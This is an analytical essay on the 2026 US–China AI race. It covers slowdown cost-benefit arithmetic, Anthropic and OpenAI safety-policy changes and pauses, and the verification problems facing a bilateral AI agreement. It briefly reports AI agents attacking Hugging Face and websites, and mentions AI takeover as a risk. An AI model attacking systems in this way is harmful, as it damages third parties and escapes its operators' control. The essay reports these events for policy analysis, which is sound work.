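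In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A Chinese model that was slightly better for three months would do little harm unless AI became decisive during those months.

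### When does slowing down pay?

Slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by more than it increases the expected harm from a Chinese lead. Both effects grow with the length of the slowdown, but at different rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and that each month of delay cuts its probability by half a percentage point. China keeps its full pace, so each month of delay uses up a month of lead. The true lead is equally likely to be anywhere between four and ten months. The table shows the expected benefit and cost for two views of how bad a Chinese lead would be:

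| Months of delay | Chance that China takes the lead | Benefit | Cost if a Chinese lead does 20 units of harm | Cost if it does 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 50% | 3.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The best length for the slowdown is four months on both views of how bad a Chinese lead would be. The slowdown does as much harm as good if it lasts 4.7 months on the more pessimistic view, or ten months on the other. After four months, each extra month lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point and raises the chance that China leads by 17 percentage points. Extending the slowdown is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead is less than 3% as bad as a catastrophe.

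The answer therefore depends on how quickly the chance of a Chinese lead rises, which China's response can change a lot. If the United States ran at half speed and China slowed to three-quarters speed, the United States could delay two months for each month of lead it gave up. It could then delay for eight months before risking its lead, which would raise the benefit from 2 to 4.

Hidden progress is the most serious problem for this calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China has already caught up in secret, so that any American slowdown would put it ahead. The expected harm from a four-month delay is then 5% of the harm from a Chinese lead. If the harm from a Chinese lead is 20, the delay is still worthwhile, because its expected harm is 1 and its benefit is about 2. If the harm from a Chinese lead is above 40, the delay is not worthwhile. People who think a Chinese lead would be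 nearly as bad as a catastrophe can therefore reasonably oppose even a short slowdown if they think the chance of hidden progress is as high as 5%.

The benefit of a slowdown also depends on how developers use the time. If they spent the four months stockpiling chips and ideas for a faster restart, each month might cut the risk by only 0.1 points. The total reduction would fall to 0.4 points, and even the small chance of hidden progress would outweigh it. The calculation also leaves out the delay to medicines and other benefits of AI, which a wasted slowdown would cause with little gain in safety.

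To help ensure that companies use the extra time well, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring them to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results, which would make it hard to pass off ordinary development as safety work. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up more lasting controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible American lead would allow, and so would start with a pause and use it to seek an agreement with China.

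## How have beliefs about the race changed what companies and governments do?

American officials usually name China when they reject limits on AI development. AI companies' safety policies mostly refer to competitors in general, and rivalry between the companies explains their decisions better than fear of China does. Neither rivalry between companies nor fear of China explains why OpenAI halted part of its most advanced work in August 2026 and again in September, or why several American states passed safety laws despite warnings that regulation would help China.

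A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision. A company that wants more revenue can blame its rivals for a decision, and a president who wants more data centres can point to China. The timing of a decision is better evidence, and so are comparisons between companies that faced the same rival. Decisions that require the decision-maker to give something up are also better evidence than speeches.

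### Competitor clauses in safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy from April 2025, requires extra safeguards once a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as cyberattack. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it expects no meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak, because a company can meet it by being slightly more careful than a reckless rival.

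Before using this clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has released the model, so a forecast that China might do so is not enough. A release by a Chinese developer or an American rival could trigger the clause.

Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom by writing, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

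Anthropic now makes the most detailed promises about competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), they apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
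- If it has strong evidence that every close competitor can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless or too secretive to judge. In most formal models of races, this situation is the most dangerous. A single Chinese company could also release Anthropic from the second promise, because that promise depends on evidence about all of Anthropic's close competitors. If seven months counts as "soon", Chinese developers already affect both promises; otherwise, only American developers do.

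### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy required specific safeguards for each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it could not keep risk acceptable. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

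In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and kept those words in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It therefore abandoned the promise based on a forecast that close rivals would not take strong precautions.

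There was good evidence that rivals were close, at least among American companies, but mixed evidence that they were careless about safety. Anthropic (2026) itself noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy.

Anthropic also gave reasons that would have applied even without competitors. It had found its own thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. Some safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Under the old policy, requiring a safeguard that Anthropic couldn't build could have meant a pause with no clear end.

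Fear of China may have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's decision by leading policymakers to favour competitiveness over safety. Anthropic complained about that shift, which made a law binding everyone less likely. But when it explained its decision, Anthropic wrote about "developers" and "competitors" and did not single out China.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding on the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break its promise later.

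### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Eleven days later it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

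In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to Astra's abilities and its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and did not mention China or any competitor. The decision implies that OpenAI considered a delay of about a month acceptable, or at least less harmful than another incident.

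That assumption was reasonable as far as China was concerned. OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September, this time stopping all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). It resumed on 1 October, so the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during the pauses, it would have lost only 12% of a seven-month lead over China, but an American rival one month behind could have almost caught up.

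OpenAI also accepted an ongoing overhead from its new monitoring, which it estimates uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute that runs the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, since not all the work in a cluster needs monitoring. Even if the overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, dividing that compute by 1.2 would shorten the lead by 12 × ln 1.2 / ln 13, or about 0.85 months, at the growth rate implied by IFP's figures.

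Anthropic made a different decision from OpenAI. In mid-August it announced that it need not pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Both companies faced the same Chinese developers, so competition from China can't explain the difference. Their policies might explain it, because OpenAI still had a rule that required a pause, and Anthropic had removed its own six months earlier. But the comparison is suggestive at most, because OpenAI had also just had a serious incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that capabilities were outstripping safety work.

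Events in August also tested Anthropic's forecast on a small scale. One leading company paused while another continued, and the company that paused stayed at the frontier and kept its ability to do safety research. The pause was too short to show what would happen over a year.

### China or commercial rivals?

Fear of China was probably not the main influence on AI companies' decisions in the summer of 2026. If it had been, companies should have become less cautious after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, when headlines claimed that the American lead had gone. Instead, OpenAI disclosed its first pause within five weeks, and Amodei proposed pacing within two months. *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (News, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him. Other events mattered more that summer, above all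 the attacks by AI agents.

Commercial rivalry fits the policies better, because the companies' promises depend on what competitors do and the closest competitors are American. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider in February that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had led it to change its policy. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Companies in this position might well support a common slowdown while refusing to go first.

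Their support for pacing in September is weaker evidence of what they would do. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, which may inconvenience OpenAI, but endorsing an essay requires almost no sacrifice. A common speed limit would also help the leading company keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Musk's company was behind, so protecting a lead can't explain his support, but a follower would also gain if the leaders slowed down.

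Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators would restrain AI companies. Banks accept supervisors because governments require them to. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic might also hope for a much better-paid job there. This objection applies whether the company's main rival is Chinese or American.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also claims that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi finds the recruiting story plausible but thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. If Amodei is right, companies competing for staff can push each other to take some precautions, though probably not to accept expensive delays.

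### What Washington has argued

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which described a race for global dominance in AI. It called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and stronger enforcement of export controls. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and testing of frontier models for national-security risks. The administration therefore used the race to justify some safety work as well as deregulation.

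By September 2026, the US government was citing the race as a reason to reject a slowdown. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he warned that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

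Bessent assumed that China was determined to race and that the winner would take all. The first assumption had some support, since Chinese companies were advancing quickly and Beijing had not offered to slow down. But nobody had tested how China would respond to an American pause, and Chinese companies would have had less American work to copy during one. The evidence for the second assumption was much weaker, because China would have to catch up and then pull far enough ahead to make American defences useless. A week later, Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that American companies were still months ahead and that the United States had most of the world's compute.

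Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 13 September, the day after its publication. He wanted to keep the American lead, but he also blamed "negative forces" for raising problems that "won't happen", and argued that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In a later post he added that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). Someone who believed the dangers were imaginary and existing powers were enough would oppose a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. Trump's statements therefore don't show that China was the decisive reason for rejecting the proposal.

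Another possible explanation is domestic politics. The Straits Times thought Bessent was answering Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. Trump had warned in August that the backlash against these projects could give China the upper hand, and in his post he alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The China argument was useful to an administration defending unpopular construction shortly before an election.

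### Do the chip sales match the fear?

In January 2026 the same administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, under an arrangement that gives the government 25% of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with the belief that nothing else matters once China pulls ahead. IFP estimates that allowing advanced chip sales could eventually shorten the US lead by about eight months, roughly twice as much as a four-month slowdown and far more than OpenAI's two pauses.

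Officials argued that selling H200s to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. This argument has some merit over a decade, because export controls have encouraged China to build its own chip industry. But Huawei could make so few chips in 2026 that most H200s would have added to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's products. The sales make sense if decisive AI is many years away, or if revenue and trade relations matter a great deal, but they are hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months could soon be decisive.

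The sales probably did little damage, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. Washington could not have counted on that, so it doesn't justify the original decision. The rental rule of November 2026 matched the stated fear much more closely. American policy looks like a compromise between staying ahead of China, selling to it and avoiding a trade war. On the day he rejected a slowdown, Trump also said that China had been "very fair with us" in recent years.

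### The China argument in legislation

In the autumn of 2026, opponents of federal AI bills cited the race with China as a reason to reject them. Speaker Johnson was the bluntest, warning that rushed regulation would lose the race. Trump argued that more guardrails could weaken the American lead. They assumed that the lead was small enough for safety rules to erase it. A long mandatory pause might do so, but the evidence did not show that testing and disclosure rules would. Alexander's estimates suggest those rules would shorten the lead by a few days.

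Supporters of regulation also appealed to American leadership. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He argued that a technical lead is worth little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. He wanted the rules to cover only the few companies at the frontier, partly to avoid driving innovation overseas. Amodei supported both safety rules and three bills to tighten chip controls, and wanted federal law to leave states free to go further.

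Both sides appeal to the rivalry, so it can't explain which side someone takes. Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December, but the China argument alone doesn't explain this, because company lobbying, an election and disputes over state powers also stood in the way.

State laws provide the clearest evidence that the race argument has limits. In 2025 its supporters in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, warning that a patchwork of laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the plan. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws, all of which OpenAI says it supported. Such laws have changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. In September Lehane endorsed four more California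 bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to back. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

China has also regulated AI during the race. Since August 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. These rules can delay a release, so Beijing will accept some delay for purposes it cares about. But the rules mostly protect political control and public order, and they exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. Regulators also softened the 2023 rules between the draft and the final version, adding more encouragement for innovation. Beijing has not yet shown that it would slow frontier research to prevent a loss of control over AI.

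## How likely is it that both countries will restrain themselves together?

There is perhaps a 7% chance that the United States and China will sign a binding agreement to limit frontier AI by the end of 2031. The chance of any joint slowdown, including an informal one, is perhaps 15%. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to the US government, to keep people involved in major military decisions. These commitments don't limit how fast either country develops AI.

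### What the two governments have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

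Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel also depends on each government first requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country.

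The next round was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as the 27th, but neither government seems to have announced by early December that it took place. The dialogue's only known results are therefore the incident channel and the promise to meet again. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

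Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise, that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

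Trump's remarks are mixed. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

### When both would rather stop

Roussel and colleagues show that whether each country would keep racing regardless of what the other did depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, whichever of them causes it.

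Suppose the states are equally capable, losing safely is worth nothing, and racing gives a state an 82% chance of beating a rival that pauses. (These follow from one of the paper's settings.) Racing against a pausing rival is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Choices | Our payoff if *C* = 1 | Our payoff if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
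| We race, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| We pause, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

When *C* is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. When *C* is between about 1.6 and about 8.9 (at 5, for example), each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, but to race if the other races. Above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

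Between those two values, a state's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If *C* is 2, pausing is better only if the state thinks that chance is at least 79%. If *C* is 5, a 20% chance is enough. Leaders who fear a catastrophe more can therefore accept weaker inspections.

The probability of catastrophe matters as well as its size. If leaders thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, *C* would have to reach 6.8 before both preferred to stop together.

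The model makes agreement look easier than it is. It values a pause at 0.50 because the pause is temporary and each state still has an even chance of winning safely afterwards. A state that expected an indefinite ban might value it much less. In the model, the states also choose only once, so neither can sign and then cheat.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is Western, including open letters, American polls and Britain's 2023 safety summit. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

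### The record of arms control

The five pairs of nuclear-armed rivals used earlier to estimate the risk of war also provide a base rate for agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their numbers of nuclear weapons in 1972, 23 years after both had the bomb. The other four pairs have never made such an agreement in a combined 180 years. With one first agreement in 203 years, Laplace's rule gives a pair without an agreement a 2 / 205 chance of reaching one each year, or about 1% a year and 5% over five years.

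The rate is higher if we count worldwide treaties. Since China's first nuclear test in 1964, China and the United States have both joined binding treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Three in 62 years works out at about 6% a year, or 28% over five years. But the nuclear treaty let both countries keep their nuclear weapons, and neither was relying on biological or chemical weapons to win a war. Frontier AI matters far more to both, so the lower rate is the better guide.

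Agreements between Washington and Moscow usually took years to negotiate:

| Agreement | Years of talks | How it held |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 | Still in force |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | 2.5 | The US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 6.5 | Never ratified, and the US dropped its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 | Ended in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating |
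| START I, 1991 | 9 | Ran its full term, to 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

The median is more than five years, and the table leaves out talks that failed. New START was quick partly because negotiators could build on START I. But several of these agreements lasted for decades, so it would not be unusual for an AI agreement to hold for a few critical years.

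Countries can restrain themselves together without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later. But informal restraint is easier to abandon than a treaty. In 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of nuclear tests, ending an unwritten pause that had lasted almost three years.

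### Why inspection is difficult

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that arms control is rare because inspections strong enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that make a country easier to attack. It finds this problem in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

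Suppose that a country would gain 30 points from undetected cheating and lose 50 if caught. Inspections then deter cheating only if they have more than a 37.5% chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement itself is worth 10 points to the country, and that perfect inspections would expose secrets worth 40, with weaker ones exposing proportionally less. The country will then accept at most a 25% chance of detection, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. If better methods halved the exposure, the country would accept up to a 50% chance, and any chance between 37.5% and 50% would work.

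The early nuclear agreements avoided the problem by covering only what each side could see from outside. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only two or three. The INF Treaty later went further by letting each side's inspectors live beside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. They checked what left the factory but didn't see how it was built.

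AI inspections would expose sensitive information. An inspector in a Chinese data centre might find smuggled chips, and Washington could punish the smuggling. The inspector would also learn where to aim sabotage. An inspector at an American company might learn training methods that would save a Chinese rival months of work.

### What an AI agreement would have to verify

Large clusters of chips are the easiest to detect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, so satellite images and electricity records have a good chance of revealing it. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would look much more like ordinary data centres, although splitting a training run between them would slow it down.

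Checking each country's total number of chips is harder. The uncertainty in China's total is easily large enough to hide a secret project. Location checks would help with new American chips, but not with Huawei's chips or chips already in China.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, that developers keep records that let inspectors confirm how they trained it, and that governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up an unmonitored stock. No country runs such a system. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because running a model's practice attempts looks much like running it for customers.

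A cap on computing power would also weaken over time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then in two years a training run under the cap would achieve as much as one nine times its size does today.

AI use in research is the hardest thing to verify, because the same coding agent can fix a website or improve a training method. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI sped up research there. A foreign inspector would have less access and more reason to suspect deception.

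Each country can now check the other's largest sites and public models fairly well, its chip total roughly, and its training runs and research hardly at all. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that a committee overseeing the checks is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Similar audits in China would give the two governments findings to exchange, though each would need a reason to believe the other's auditors.

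### How the gap changes the wish to sign

A large gap makes the follower reluctant to pause, because a pause could keep it in second place. Suppose that in the model the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *C* is 3. The follower then gets 0.10 if both pause but 0.13 if it races alone, so it would break the agreement. If the states were level, both would keep it. Consistent with this, China refused to join American–Russian nuclear arms talks in 2020 on the grounds that its arsenal was far smaller.

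A small gap creates a different difficulty, because a little cheating could change who leads. The United States could tolerate inspections that took three months to catch China racing in secret if it led by seven months, but not if it led by two. China has no such margin in either case, because three months of undetected American progress would add to the American lead.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks America's current lead makes cooperation harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suspects that September's modest results were near the limit of what the US–China relationship allows.

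The two countries would also disagree about the terms. If both halved the compute they use for research, the leading American labs would keep their 16-to-1 advantage, whereas an equal ceiling would remove it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a fixed ratio, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five of Britain's or America's. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. A limit on model capabilities, set above the level either country has reached, might be easier to accept because it would restrict the leader first.

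### Forecasts and the events that should change them

No major forecasting site appears to publish a current probability for a binding US–China limit on frontier AI. In September, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon but modest steps were possible (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The 7% estimate starts from the 5% base rate. Recent incidents and the new dialogue raise it, while the lack of verification and Trump's hostility to international rules limit the increase. The chance by the end of 2027 is about 1%, since even willing governments would need time to negotiate. A joint written statement on AI risks by then is much more likely, at perhaps 50%, because it need not commit either country to restraint. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did not have to give up any weapons when they jointly declared in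 Shenzhen that nuclear war "must never be fought".

The next test is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* also lists a trade deadline on 10 January and an American tariff hearing on 25 January. These dates matter because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over chips could stop the dialogue. On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the new limits on rented computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

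A cancelled meeting should lower the estimate only slightly, because diplomats often reschedule. A published text that defined reportable incidents and let each side's experts visit the other's data centres should change it far more. If such a text were four times as likely when the two countries were heading for a binding agreement as when they were not, it would raise an estimate of 7% to about 23%.

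A serious accident could do more than any summit to make both countries restrain themselves, especially if it harmed both and neither could blame the other. An American election could undo any progress. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center argues in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing is already preparing for a harder American line after Trump leaves office, according to United Daily News. Any agreement that takes the usual five years to negotiate would have to survive that change of president.
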